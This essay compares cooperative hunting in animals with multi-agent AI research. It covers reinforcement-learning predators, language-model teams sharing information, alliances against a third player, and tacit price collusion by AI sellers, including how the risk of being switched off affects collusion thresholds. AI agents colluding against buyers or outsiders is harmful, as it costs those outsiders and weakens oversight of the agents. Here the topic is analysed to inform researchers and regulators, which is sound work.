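In *Achilles' heel of sociality revealed by energetic poverty trap in cursorial hunters*, Rasmussen, Gusset and colleagues found a limit to this advantage. They used data from 22 packs to model the energy costs and benefits of hunting together. The net rate of energy intake rose quickly up to a pack size of five, peaked at ten and then declined. Larger packs had shorter chases but spent more time foraging.

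In the Zambian ecosystems, large wild dog packs look worse once effort is counted, because they work harder than small packs without taking heavier prey. Creel and colleagues found this extra effort using motion-sensor data from 13 packs, even after allowing for local prey and lions. Packs in Kafue, the more heavily poached ecosystem, averaged 6.5 adults, compared with 9.8 in the Selous.

To find out whether particular dogs are free riding, researchers need to follow every member of a pack at once, because comparisons between packs cannot show it. For *Additive opportunistic capture explains group hunting benefits in African wild dogs* (2016), Hubel, Myatt and colleagues put tracking collars on all six adults of a pack in northern Botswana and recorded 1,119 chases. A dog's chase ended in a kill 15.5% of the time, and its chances were not detectably better when others ran too. The pack, which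 shared the meat, made more kills when more dogs ran, but only as many as the dogs' separate chances would predict.

The team's companion article, *Energy cost and return for hunting in African wild dogs and cheetahs* (2016), has enough figures to test, using the participation condition, whether a dog does better by letting the others run. A dog uses about 0.30 megajoules searching for prey and chasing it. A dog that follows at a trot covers about half the chase distance and, on the same assumptions, uses about 0.18. One kill can give each dog up to 21 megajoules, and a 40-kilogram impala is enough for all six.

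Suppose the other five dogs are all chasing. The chance that every one of them fails is 0.845⁵, or 0.43. The sixth dog therefore raises the chance of at least one kill by

0.43 × 0.155 ≈ 0.067

For a dog that can eat only one full meal, this is worth up to 1.4 megajoules, about twelve times the extra 0.12 megajoules it uses by chasing. The calculation leaves out injuries, which could change the result for dangerous prey. But with prey like impala, a dog in a pack this small has good reason to run, even though it would get a share without running.

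The dominant male and female started and joined the fewest group chases. Dominant dogs usually eat first, so they might have less reason to make an effort. But the female was pregnant for part of the study and the male died before it ended, so this pack provides only weak evidence of free riding.

### Lions do not punish laggards

Members of a group could discourage free riding by punishing it. The best-known test with lions concerns territorial defence, because researchers can stage an intrusion with a loudspeaker. Grinnell (2002), in *Modes of Cooperation During Territorial Defense by African Lions*, describes how Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer played the roars of unfamiliar females to eight prides, 6 to 15 times each over two years. Some females consistently led the approach to the loudspeaker, while others consistently lagged behind.

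The leaders noticed when a companion lagged. Heinsohn and Packer played roars to leaders paired with either another leader or a laggard. Leaders paired with a laggard approached more slowly and watched their companion more closely, but they still approached. ProSocial World (2022) reports that the researchers looked for an advantage that might compensate the leaders and found none. The leaders were not socially dominant, did not have more offspring, and did not punish the laggards.

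Grinnell suggests that tolerating a laggard may harm a leader less than losing the territory or a companion would. Females protect their cubs from infanticidal males much better in groups than alone, so even an unreliable companion may be worth keeping. Companions also help males gain residence in a pride. Only one of 29 lone males succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 coalitions of four or more.

Resident males appear to cooperate whatever their companions do. They advanced on the loudspeaker in all 28 tests where the apparent intruders roughly matched them in number. A lone defender facing three apparent intruders advanced in three of eight tests. Male coalitions last less than three years on average, so a male that loses his pride may lose his only chance to reproduce. When this much is at stake, an animal can meet the participation condition even if others don't help.

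Defending a territory differs from hunting because intruders can fight back and losing a territory affects the pride for years. Leaders might be less patient with a companion that missed a warthog hunt. Still, the lions show that a coalition can persist when some members regularly contribute less and the others don't punish them.

### Groups that exist before the hunt

Packer and Ruttan suggested that many predators hunt together because they already live together, which raises the question of what besides hunting keeps a group together. Packer, David Scheel and Anne Pusey addressed this question in a 1990 article on Serengeti lions, subtitled "food is not enough".

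The researchers followed groups of lions 39 times, for 96 hours each time, and recorded how much the lions ate. When prey was scarce, females would have fed best alone or in groups of five or six. But as Packer explains to Sridhar, mothers raising cubs together in groups of three or four have to stay together to protect them, even though the group is too large to feed efficiently. Packer treats belonging to a group and joining a hunt as separate decisions.

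Recent work on the same population supports that separation. *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions* (Hughes, 2026) describes a study in which the biologist John Fryxell and colleagues modelled lions hunting wildebeest, using 12 years of data on hunting groups. They compared two explanations for large prides. One was that lions catch more by cooperating. The other, which fitted better, was that prides split into small hunting groups, whose members usually don't work together, and later reunite. The reunited pride shares information, raises cubs and defends its territory.

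Wolves do not seem to stay in large packs for the food either. *Effect of Sociality and Season on Gray Wolf (Canis lupus) Foraging Behavior* reports that the food available to each wolf falls as the pack grows. In the Selous, however, wild dogs in large packs gained more energy from hunting than those in smaller ones.

A group that exists for other reasons can survive poor returns from joint hunting, and its members may cooperate again when they meet harder prey. Teams of AI agents often start out this way because an operator puts them together. For these teams, the participation condition matters more than the joining condition. If every agent receives the team's full reward, *s* in the formula is 1, and extra members weaken an agent's incentive only if they reduce the difference its own effort makes.

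## Coordination or parallel action? Roles in wild hunts and in trained agents

A lioness who lies in the grass while her companions circle a herd may be free riding or waiting for them to drive an antelope towards her. Animals that rush at the same prey may be working together or each hunting for itself. To tell these cases apart, biologists have looked at how hunters move, how often they succeed and how they respond to one another.

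### Four levels of joint action

In 1989 Boesch and a colleague proposed a scale with four levels:

- Similarity: the hunters do similar things to the same prey.
- Synchrony: they also match their actions in time.
- Coordination: they match their actions in both time and space. Wild dogs do this when they fan out behind a zebra and chase it from different directions.
- Collaboration: they take different roles that complement one another, such as driving the prey and lying in ambush.

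(The third level is narrower than the everyday meaning of coordination, which covers collaboration too.)

The first three levels describe only behaviour. For the fourth, Boesch adds a claim about minds, that hunters can take complementary roles only if each considers what the others are doing. Simulations of hunting have since cast doubt on that claim.

### Drivers, chasers, blockers and ambushers

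Hunts at Taï usually start with the chimpanzees gathering silently beneath colobus monkeys. One chimpanzee then climbs a tree and sets the monkeys moving. The others follow on the ground and climb where they can steer the monkeys or cut them off. Between 1987 and 1995, Boesch's team recorded 1,402 moves by 13 males in 248 hunts and sorted the moves into four roles. The figure for blockers is the remainder after subtracting the other three roles from the total.

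| Role | What the hunter does | Share of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Follows the monkeys in one direction without trying to catch up | 40% |
| Chaser | Pursues the monkeys at speed and tries to catch one | 27% |
| Ambusher | Hides where no monkey has arrived yet and rushes out when one does | 21% |
| Blocker | Climbs a tree to close off an escape route | 12% |

Every male performed all four roles, and some made five or six moves in a single hunt.

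The ambushes are the best evidence that the hunters think ahead. Boesch distinguishes three kinds of anticipation. In a half anticipation, the chimpanzee goes to the tree he expects the monkeys to reach but waits at its foot until they get there. In a full anticipation, he climbs it before they arrive. In a double anticipation, he allows for how another chimpanzee's next move will affect the monkeys. The team recorded 262 anticipations, and colobus monkeys came to the chosen tree in all but four.

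That error rate is low, but about two-thirds of these moves were half anticipations, in which the hunter committed himself only once the monkeys had confirmed his guess. Wrong guesses may also be harder to spot, since observers may not recognize that a chimpanzee in an empty tree is hunting. Only double anticipation requires a hunter to predict what his partners will do, and it was very rare. Boesch counts eight cases in describing the hunts, five of them by a male called Brutus, and 17 in the records of who ate meat.

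Male chimpanzees began to hunt at about age ten, and only those over 30 routinely made full anticipations. Boesch takes this long apprenticeship as a sign of how much a hunter has to understand. But hunters could also become good ambushers through 20 years of trial and error.

Boesch also argues that the chimpanzees keep track of one another's contributions, because they let some hunters eat more than others. Hunters who caught the monkey ate for 59 minutes on average, and ambushers who made a full anticipation but no catch ate for 45. Drivers and chasers who made no catch ate for 24 minutes, slightly less than bystanders, who ate for 28. Driving is the most common role at Taï, yet a driver seems to gain little from it unless he catches the monkey himself.

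An experiment with captive chimpanzees did not find such a rule. In *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* (2019), John, Duguid and colleagues gave groups of three a food source that one animal could monopolise. Sometimes two had to cooperate to get the food, and sometimes one could get it alone. How much the others ate depended mainly on how close they were when the first chimpanzee obtained the food, and whether they had cooperated made no difference. Boesch had considered whether proximity explained sharing at Taï and rejected the idea, because the chimpanzees there first crowd around the captor and scream, and eat very little until they have calmed down. Samuni and colleagues' finding that hunters were more likely than bystanders to get meat, however hard they begged, also suggests that taking part matters at Taï. So Taï chimpanzees may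 well reward certain roles, but chimpanzees in general do not seem to.

### Wings and centres

Lions at Etosha divide the work too. Stander (1992), in *Cooperative hunting in lions*, analysed 486 group hunts by four prides on open plains. He could recognise most of the lionesses by their brand marks. Some lionesses, the "wings", circled the prey, stalking about 320 metres on average. Others, the "centres", moved only about 30 metres and waited. Wings usually started the attack, and the prey often fled towards the centres. Ambushes accounted for 73% of the lions' catches of large or fast animals.

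Effort alone is a poor guide to how much a lion contributes to a hunt. On the Serengeti, Scheel and Packer classed lions as refraining from the hunt if they stalked only a short way and then stayed out of the chase. A centre could easily be mistaken for one of these free riders. But in the Etosha pride that Stander followed most closely, centres made 34 kills and wings made 26.

Each lioness tended to return to the same position. In 398 hunts by that pride, the lions succeeded 17% of the time when more than half of them were in their preferred positions and 7% of the time otherwise. The 7% represents only about four kills, and lionesses may find it easier to take up their usual positions when the prey is already well placed.

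Stander has better evidence that the lionesses responded to one another. Two of them, numbers 34 and 39, hunted as a pair 145 times. Stander divided the area around the prey into seven positions, from far left to far right. In 116 of the hunts, number 34 took one of the three leftmost positions, and number 39 was always to her right. In the other 29, number 34 was on the right, and number 39 was always to her left. They seemed to be keeping the prey between them, so that an animal fleeing from one would run towards the other. A third lioness hunted mostly on the right when number 34 was on the left, and more often on the left when number 34 was absent. A young female, however, chose her positions without regard to her mother or two other experienced lionesses.

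Stander calls this division of labour but writes that he does "not presuppose conscious decision-making by individuals".

Lions also hunt differently depending on the prey. According to *Beneficial laggards*, each lion pursues its own animal when the prey is small, but several lions must surround larger or faster prey. The same lions can therefore act in parallel in one hunt and divide the work in another.

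### Groups compared with independent hunters

Success rates provide a rough test of whether hunters help one another at all. If they don't, a group should succeed only as often as the earlier formula for independent hunters, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, predicts. The table applies the formula to groups of two at Gombe, the smallest possible size, and to the average group sizes at Taï (3.4 hunters) and Etosha (3.6).

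| Population | Lone hunters succeed | Independent hunters in a group would succeed | Groups actually succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, Gombe | 32% | at least 54% | 56% |
| Chimpanzees, Taï | 16% | about 45% | 61% |
| Lions, Etosha | 2.3% | about 8% | 27% |

Groups at Gombe did little better than two chimpanzees hunting independently would have done. The wild dogs in Botswana also made only as many kills as would be expected if each dog had hunted independently. The gap is large at Etosha, where it would take nearly 14 independent lionesses to succeed 27% of the time. The success rates for lone hunters are uncertain, since lone hunts were few at Taï and very rare at Etosha, but error is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

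Hunters that beat the formula must be making one another more effective, but they may not be coordinating, because prey that flees from one hunter may run into another by chance.

### Hunters who go first

Biologists call it by-product cooperation when animals benefit one another while each does only what is best for itself at that moment. The anthropologist Ian Gilby and his colleagues think this explains many group hunts by chimpanzees.

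Colobus males defend their group aggressively and often effectively, so a chimpanzee who attacks alone takes a risk, and each should prefer to wait for another to go first. It is therefore puzzling that larger parties hunt more. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, the chance that a party will hunt when it meets monkeys rises from less than 5% with two male chimpanzees to about 40% with ten.

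At Kanyawara, Gilby's team found that two of 11 adult males accounted for much of this effect. The Harvard Gazette's *Chimpanzees have 'top guns' on hunts* reports that adding one of these "impact hunters" to a party made a hunt more likely, while adding a different male did not. Hunts were rare when both were absent. One of the two was the top-ranking male, but the other was not especially high-ranking or physically striking. Both were willing to hunt and had a high success rate.

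A larger study, *Impact hunters catalyse cooperative hunting* (2015), drew on 70 years of data from Kanyawara and two communities at Gombe. It identified five impact hunters, males who attacked first more often than chance would predict, in two of the three communities. Gilby and his colleagues argue that the first attack spreads the monkeys' defences and gives reluctant males an opening. In the participation condition, this makes hunting easier for everyone who joins later and may raise each joiner's chance of a catch. ASU News' *Chaos or collaboration?* (2015) describes the chimpanzees' strategy as "every chimpanzee for himself".

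Hunting declined at Gombe after one impact hunter died, and at Kanyawara after another stopped hunting often. Both declines are consistent with the explanation, but also with the other males simply having followed a leader. Two cases also cannot rule out that other changes in those communities caused the declines. The third community had no impact hunters, and its males were more likely to hunt when more females were present, which neither explanation predicts.

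None of these communities is at Taï, where the tall trees make partners more useful, so Boesch and Gilby can both be right.

### A pack with two rules

Computer simulations allow a stricter test, because the programmer knows exactly what each hunter takes into account. Muro, Escobedo and colleagues (2011), in *Wolf-Pack (Canis lupus) Hunting Strategies Emerge From Simple Rules in Computational Simulations*, gave every simulated wolf the same two rules:

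1. Move towards the prey until you reach a minimum safe distance.
2. Once you are close enough, move away from the other wolves.

The wolves tracked the prey, pursued it and encircled it until it stopped moving. When the prey tried to break out, a wolf sometimes circled round and seemed to lie in ambush, according to Discover's *Wolves may not need to be smart to hunt in packs*. The wolves did not communicate, and neither rule they followed called for encircling or ambushing the prey.

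The second rule would also put two lionesses on opposite sides of their prey, where numbers 34 and 39 usually were. Hunters may not even need that rule. *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning* describes simulations in which "lazy" chasers, which mostly kept their positions and wandered at random, helped the active chasers trap the target in a pincer movement.

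Real wolves may be doing something cleverer that looks the same. The simulations show only that encirclement is weak evidence of planning.

Signals between hunters are not conclusive either. Groupers, which are predatory reef fish, signal to moray eels to start a joint hunt. *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels* offers a practical reason: morays are usually inactive by day, so a grouper has to rouse one. The study suggests that chimpanzee populations, too, may hunt differently because their surroundings differ, not because some think in more complex ways.

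### Wolves that learned

Muro's simulated wolves followed rules that people had written. With reinforcement learning, researchers set only the rewards, so they can test whether changing the reward structure makes agents act together.

An early example is the Wolfpack game, in which two wolves chase prey across a grid. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced the game. When either wolf touched the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, received a reward. The reward was larger when both wolves were nearby, because the researchers reasoned that two wolves can better protect a carcass from scavengers. Each wolf learned separately and treated the other as part of its surroundings.

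The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the capture radius wider. They found two ways to do it. In one, they met first and then went after the prey together. In the other, a wolf found the prey and waited nearby until its partner arrived.

The researchers also varied the size of the wolves' neural networks, and wolves with larger networks made fewer lone captures. In a second game, where agents gathered apples and could temporarily knock out a rival with a beam, larger networks made agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by arguing that hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone, and that hitting a rival is harder to learn than picking apples. On this account, more capable agents become better at whatever the rewards favour, whether that is cooperation or attack.

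In both of DeepMind's games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less, whereas in the repeated pricing games described earlier, players who care more about the future find it easier to keep prices high. DeepMind's agents treated one another as part of the environment and did not reason about how a partner was learning, so the theory of repeated games may not apply to such agents. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit".

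### Chasers and blockers without a plan

A later experiment tested Boesch's fourth level more directly. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, put one to three predators and one prey, all of which learned, in a small square area for up to 30 seconds. The predators could accelerate at 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's rate. A catch earned a point for every predator under shared reward, but only for the predator that made it under individual reward. This distinction didn't apply to a lone predator, so there were 15 conditions.

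Each predator had its own neural network, which used positions and speeds to select a direction of acceleration. The predators could not send messages, and the researchers gave them no mechanism for working out what another agent wanted or intended.

Predators at least as fast as the prey almost always caught it, even alone, so partners made little difference. Slower predators rarely succeeded alone and did much better in groups. In three of the four conditions with slow groups, success rose far more than the formula for independent hunters predicts. The exception was pairs of predators rewarded individually.

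The predators' paths show why. With individual rewards, both predators spent their time in much the same places as the prey (their location maps had correlations of 0.83 and 0.78 with the prey's). With shared reward, one predator's map still resembled the prey's (0.65), but the other's was almost uncorrelated with it (0.01). One had become a chaser and the other a blocker. In a typical example from the same starting positions, the pair with shared reward caught the prey in three seconds, while the pair with individual rewards had not caught it after 30 seconds.

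This matches the pattern among wild chimpanzees, which divide the work of hunting far more at Taï, where hunts are hard and meat is shared, than at Gombe. It also contradicts Boesch's claim that complementary roles require each hunter to consider the others, because these agents only linked situations to actions that had earned reward before. Tsutsui and colleagues examined the networks and found that the predators with shared reward had organised situations by the distances between predators and prey. Predators programmed by hand with simple distance rules behaved similarly.

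The learned behaviour also worked against prey of a kind the predators had not met. Human players steered the prey with a joystick, and groups of predators again did better than lone ones. A lone predator sometimes got stuck in one place, apparently because human prey put it in unfamiliar situations. Groups rarely had that problem. (The humans escaped less often than the trained prey had.)

In groups of three, predators with individual rewards succeeded about as often as those with a shared reward. The individually rewarded predators sometimes blocked the prey's escape by using the edge of the area and one another's pursuit, even though each was pursuing its own reward.

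### When agents stop telling one another things

Shared reward is still common in this kind of research. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains eight predators to catch four prey and gives the whole team 10 points for each capture. A 2026 experiment shows when shared reward matters for language-model agents.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four small language models to decide for themselves when to work alone and when to exchange messages. Nobody assigned roles or a leader. The whole team received the same reward:

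*R* = *S* × (1 − 0.25 × share of the text allowance used)

*S* is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Successful teams therefore receive a higher reward when they write less. In a comparison condition, agents could still exchange messages, but each received a reward only for its own success.

In the first task, each agent held a private number, and an agent had to submit all four in order. Teams with shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams with individual rewards. During training, the agents with shared reward learned to send their numbers to everyone once, without first checking what the others had sent. With individual rewards, agents increasingly waited to see the others' numbers before revealing their own, and by the end many stayed silent. For an agent with an individual reward, sending a number uses up text and helps only the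 others, so it fails the participation condition however many teammates there are.

The second task was to find the exit from a branching maze, which any agent could do alone. Success did not differ significantly between the two reward rules, and teams with individual rewards still beat four agents that had trained separately. Jha and colleagues explain that a teammate's report helps an agent find the exit and earn its own reward. This is a better explanation of why agents read reports than of why they send them. The maze agents, unlike the number agents, had started from demonstrations that included messages, so some of the reporting may have carried over from those demonstrations because the reward did not discourage it.

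In the maze, the researchers could also test for a division of labour in a way nobody can with wild animals, by training some teams with messaging switched off. Those teams' success rate was 19 percentage points lower, and their agents' searches overlapped in many more rooms. Every agent saw the doors listed in the same order, so teams without messages tended to crowd through the first door and did much worse when the exit was behind the third. Teams with messages did about equally well wherever the exit was.

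No outsider loses anything in either task, and the results come from small models with one training run per condition. But the first task resembles a coalition whose members each hold information the others need, such as sellers who each know only their own customers. If each agent in such a group earns only its own reward, it may not learn to share what it knows, even when it can communicate with the others.

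### Alliances against another player

In Wolfpack, the designers wrote a bonus for joint captures into the rewards. A harder test is whether agents will form an alliance when each has its own reward and could gain by betraying its partner. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies this in games where whatever one player gains, the others lose. The victim of an alliance is therefore another player, who can act and bargain, not an outsider.

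Hughes and colleagues looked for what they call an alliance dilemma in three-player games. Suppose one player sticks to a fixed strategy. The game has an alliance dilemma if the other two would then do best as a pair by cooperating, but each has a reason not to, either greed (it could gain by exploiting its partner) or fear (its partner might exploit it). They generated 1,000 symmetrical games with two actions per player, and 54% contained such a dilemma.

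In a game called Matching, three players each pick one of two actions. If all three match, each gets a third of a point. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get half a point each. When one player always picks the same action, the other two should both pick the opposite. Agents trained by trial and error nearly always learned to copy that player instead, and got only a third of a point each. An agent that switched by itself would be the odd one out and get nothing, like a hunter who waits alone for the stag.

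The same thing happened in a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and on every turn gives one to another player or throws it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins one point, and players who tie share it. Two players who swapped chips would get half a point each, but either could accept gifts and return none. Three independent learners soon threw away all their chips and got a third of a point each. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied the first player's moves, the first player learned to give, and the pair left the remaining player with no share of the point.

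Hughes and colleagues then let agents sign contracts. If two players proposed the same exchange, both had to carry it out. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they consistently beat the third, which got nothing. In a softer version, an agent that broke its promise lost a point. Agents at first learned not to sign, because their early moves were random and they often broke their promises. The researchers had to push them into signing during training before they learned that contracts could benefit them. After that, agents formed pairs, but they gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts.

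The researchers compare the resulting flow of chips to a growing economy, but the prize is always one point. The allies gain a sixth of a point each, all of it from the player they leave out.

That player can offer one of the allies a deal of its own, which buyers and monkeys cannot do. When all three agents could sign contracts, they competed for partners. An outsider cannot compete in this way, so an alliance against an outsider has one less threat to its stability. However, sellers cannot ask a court to enforce a price-fixing agreement, so they would need a substitute. One possibility, based on the copying program, is a partner that reliably returns whatever it receives.

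### Planning and the outsider's loss

Agents that plan nothing can still take roles, encircle their prey and succeed often. Better evidence comes from changing one agent's situation and watching how the others respond. Stander could only compare hunts with and without a particular lioness, and Gilby's team had to wait for an impact hunter to die. With artificial agents, researchers can switch off messages or replace a partner with a program that copies, just as they can force a pricing algorithm to cut its price and see how its rivals react. A response shows that an agent's behaviour depends on its partner's, but not that the agent foresaw anything, since Tsutsui's blockers also depended on their chasers. Evidence of planning would have to show an agent preparing for something its partner had not yet done, and the few double anticipations at Taï come closest to this.

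Whether the hunters had a plan makes no difference to the prey. Three predators that each wanted the point for themselves caught the trained prey about as often as three that shared it. By the definition used here, only coordinated action counts as collusion, so hunters that help one another more than they hinder one another, but never adjust to one another, are not colluding. A regulator who looked only for collusion would find none, even though the prey would still be killed.

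The difference matters more to anyone trying to prevent the loss. Blocking messages won't stop a group that never needed them. Removing the agent that goes first may help, as it seems to have helped the colobus at Gombe. Rewarding agents individually broke up the pair of predators and the team with private numbers, but not the three predators or the team in the maze. These experiments suggest that individual rewards weaken a group mainly when some member must do work that brings reward only to the others. If each agent already helps the others by pursuing its own reward, separating their rewards may leave the outsider no safer.

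## Writing down the payoffs of AI agents and of the outsider

Researchers can only estimate what a wolf gains by joining a hunt. The payoffs of AI agents are easier to find, because somebody wrote the agents' rewards, or at least the instructions that stand in for them. Anyone who wants to know whether a group of agents will combine against an outsider can therefore start by listing the following:

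1. The agents and the outsider.
2. *N*, what each agent earns per round when every agent acts only for itself (N for Nash equilibrium).
3. *C*, what each agent earns per round when they all coordinate.
4. *D*, what one agent earns in the round when it breaks ranks and the others don't.
5. The rule that divides the proceeds. This may be a formula in the reward, or it may just be customers choosing between sellers.
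6. What the outsider loses per round, compared with a round in which every agent acts for itself.

If *C* is no higher than *N*, the joining condition fails. If *C* is higher than both *N* and *D*, the game is a stag hunt. If *D* is higher than *C* and *C* is higher than *N*, each agent prefers the coalition to open competition but would do even better, for one round, by betraying it. Whether such a coalition can last depends on what happens in later rounds.

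### The stability condition

Suppose the agents coordinate until one of them breaks ranks, and from then on each acts only for itself. Let δ be the discount factor. An agent that never breaks ranks earns

*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C* ÷ (1 − δ)

An agent that breaks ranks now earns *D* once and *N* in every later round:

*D* + δ*N* + δ²*N* + … = *D* + δ*N* ÷ (1 − δ)

Staying is at least as good as leaving if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *C* ≥ (1 − δ)*D* + δ*N*, and rearranging gives the stability condition:

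δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) ÷ (*D* − *N*)

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus *C* − *N*, the loss in each later round. The larger this loss is relative to the gain, the less patient the agents need to be to keep coordinating.

For the two soft-drink makers described earlier, undercutting gains $2 million at once and costs $1 million in each later month, so their threshold is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. For the three textbook firms that couldn't hold their price in a single round, undercutting gains a firm $12 once and then costs it $36 in every later round, because its profit falls from $60 to $24. Their threshold is only 12 ÷ 48, or 0.25, so if they met repeatedly, they could keep the price up unless they cared very little about the future.

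*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same condition for two sellers who each keep some customers when the other charges less. In this model the threshold rises with the agreed price, so a small price increase is easier to sustain than the monopoly price.

The condition shows only that a coalition can last. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) acknowledge that economic theory does not predict which of the possible equilibria an industry will reach. Patient sellers who have always competed may go on competing.

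### A hundred buyers

In an example market, 100 buyers each buy one unit per round if the price is 20 or less. Each unit costs 10 to make. When *n* identical sellers charge the same price, they share the buyers equally. If prices differ, everyone buys from the cheapest seller.

| What happens in the round | The first seller earns | Each other seller earns | What the buyers save, compared with paying 20 |
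|---|---|---|---|
| All sellers charge 10 | 0 (*N*) | 0 | 1,000 |
| All sellers charge 20 | 1,000 ÷ *n* (*C*) | 1,000 ÷ *n* | 0 |
| The first charges just under 20, the others 20 | about 1,000 (*D*) | 0 | almost 0 |

The threshold is (1,000 − 1,000 ÷ *n*) ÷ 1,000, which simplifies to 1 − 1/*n*. Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. Ivaldi and colleagues give two reasons why an extra seller makes the coalition harder to sustain. Each member gets a smaller share of the joint profit, so defecting loses it less later, and it can gain more immediately because there are more rivals to take customers from.

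The coalition costs the buyers 1,000 a round, or 10 each. The sellers gain the same amount because buyers still purchase as much as before, unlike in the textbook market. A seller that leaves the coalition barely helps the buyers at first, since they still pay nearly 20. They benefit only when the other sellers retaliate.

The stability condition does not include the buyers' loss. With 100,000 buyers instead of 100, *C* and *D* would both be a thousand times larger, but the threshold would be the same. The threshold therefore cannot be used to judge how much harm a coalition would do, or the potential harm to judge whether the coalition would hold.

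Punishment can't be any harsher in this market, since a seller can always earn zero by selling nothing. In markets where competing sellers still make a profit, retaliation can push a cheater's payoff below *N* for a while. Ivaldi and colleagues mention shipping companies that, according to a European competition case, chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly against one rival's vessels. If the other members are willing to bear the cost of such retaliation, a coalition can survive even when its members are less patient than the condition requires.

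### How patient is an AI agent?

For a company, the discount factor depends mainly on the interest rate. Ivaldi and colleagues show that *n* sellers can hold their price if the interest rate per round is no more than 1 ÷ (*n* − 1), which is 100% for two sellers and about 14% for eight. Shorter rounds have a lower interest rate per round, so they allow larger coalitions. At 5% interest a year, sellers who change their prices once a day have a discount factor of about 0.9999 per round, and the condition would allow a coalition of about 7,500 sellers.

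A coalition that large is unlikely, but the figure shows that impatience rarely stops agents from coordinating when they act often. They are more likely to fail because they never agree on a price or can't tell who has cheated.

An AI agent, however, can be more or less patient than its owner. In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually sets the discount factor before training. For language-model agents, Keppo and colleagues treat the planning horizon in the prompt as the equivalent, and their agents set higher prices when told to value the future. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.95, which would be high enough for 20 sellers to keep prices high in the 100-buyer market.

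The agents also need to expect another round. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish cheating in it. Each agent then has a reason to cheat in that round, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. However, Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, note that human players often manage some cooperation even when they know when the game will end.

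Uncertainty about survival has the same effect as impatience. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that face a 20% chance in each round of being wiped out by a newcomer with a better product. This raises the lowest discount factor at which the firms can sustain collusion from 0.5 to 0.625. The same calculation would apply to two agents that an operator might switch off, if their rewards stop at that point. If a replacement agent inherits the business and the programmers trained both agents on the owner's long-run profit, the risk of being switched off changes this threshold little.

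### Changing one thing at a time

Each row of the next table changes one feature of the 100-buyer market. The last column gives the buyers' loss if the sellers keep charging the highest price that buyers will pay.

| Change | Threshold, two sellers | Threshold, eight sellers | Buyers' loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1,000 |
| Rivals detect only half of all price cuts | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1,000 |
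| One seller gets 40% of an equal share | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1,000 |
| Buyers can get the product elsewhere for 15 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 500 |
| One purchaser buys for everyone and can delay orders | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1,000 |
| Half of each seller's reward comes from a common pool | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1,000 |
| All of each seller's reward comes from a common pool | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

**Secret price cuts.** If a price cut goes unnoticed, retaliation does not follow. Keppo and colleagues let ρ be the chance that a rival detects a cut, and assume that nobody raises a false alarm. The threshold becomes

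(*D* − *C*) ÷ ((*D* − *C*) + ρ(*C* − *N*))

With two sellers in the 100-buyer market, the minimum discount factor is 1 ÷ (1 + ρ), where ρ is the probability that a rival notices a price cut. If rivals notice only one cut in ten, the pair needs a discount factor of at least 0.91.

Colluding sellers can also mistake bad luck for cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues describe two sellers who see only their own sales, in a market where demand sometimes vanishes for a round. A seller who sells nothing can't tell whether demand vanished or its partner undercut it. It can't ignore the loss, since its partner could then cheat and blame bad luck. The best the pair can do is start a price war after every bad round and end it after a fixed time. Buyers therefore sometimes get low prices even though no one has cheated. If demand vanishes more than half the time, the sellers can't sustain the coalition.

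Experiments with people suggest that openness doesn't always help sellers collude. Huck et al. (2000), in *Does Information about Competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, told some players what each rival had done and earned, and gave others only averages. The players with more information competed harder. One reason, Suetens and Potters suggest, is that players who can see profits may copy whoever earned the most in the last round. When sellers choose how much to produce, the top earner is often the one that produced the most, so copying it raises output and lowers prices.

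When sellers split the buyers unequally, the seller with the smallest share has the most to gain by ceasing to coordinate. A seller with a fraction *s* of the buyers will keep coordinating only if its discount factor is at least 1 − *s*. If two sellers split 100 buyers 20 to 80, the smaller one needs a discount factor of at least 0.8, as each of five equal sellers would, and the larger one needs at least 0.2.

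Shares are often unequal for a reason, such as different costs. Suppose one of two sellers can make a unit for 8 and the other for 10. At a price of 20, the lower-cost seller earns 600 a round from half the buyers. If the coalition collapses, it can charge just under 10 and still make almost 200, so it has less to lose from a price war. Its threshold is (1,200 − 600) ÷ (1,200 − 200), or 0.6. By the method of Ivaldi and colleagues, the coalition is most stable when the lower-cost seller gets about 55% of the buyers, which gives both sellers a threshold of about 0.55. An unequal split can therefore make a coalition of unequal members more stable, but not as stable as a coalition of two equals.

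A larger share of the buyers can also keep an impatient seller from undercutting the others. Take three sellers, two with a discount factor of 0.9 and one with a discount factor of 0.3. With equal shares, the impatient seller would undercut the others at once. But the two patient sellers need only 10% of the buyers each to keep colluding. That leaves 80% for the third, who then needs a discount factor of only 0.2. A group with one short-sighted agent can therefore keep colluding, though it is hard to see how sellers would arrive at such an unequal division without discussing it.

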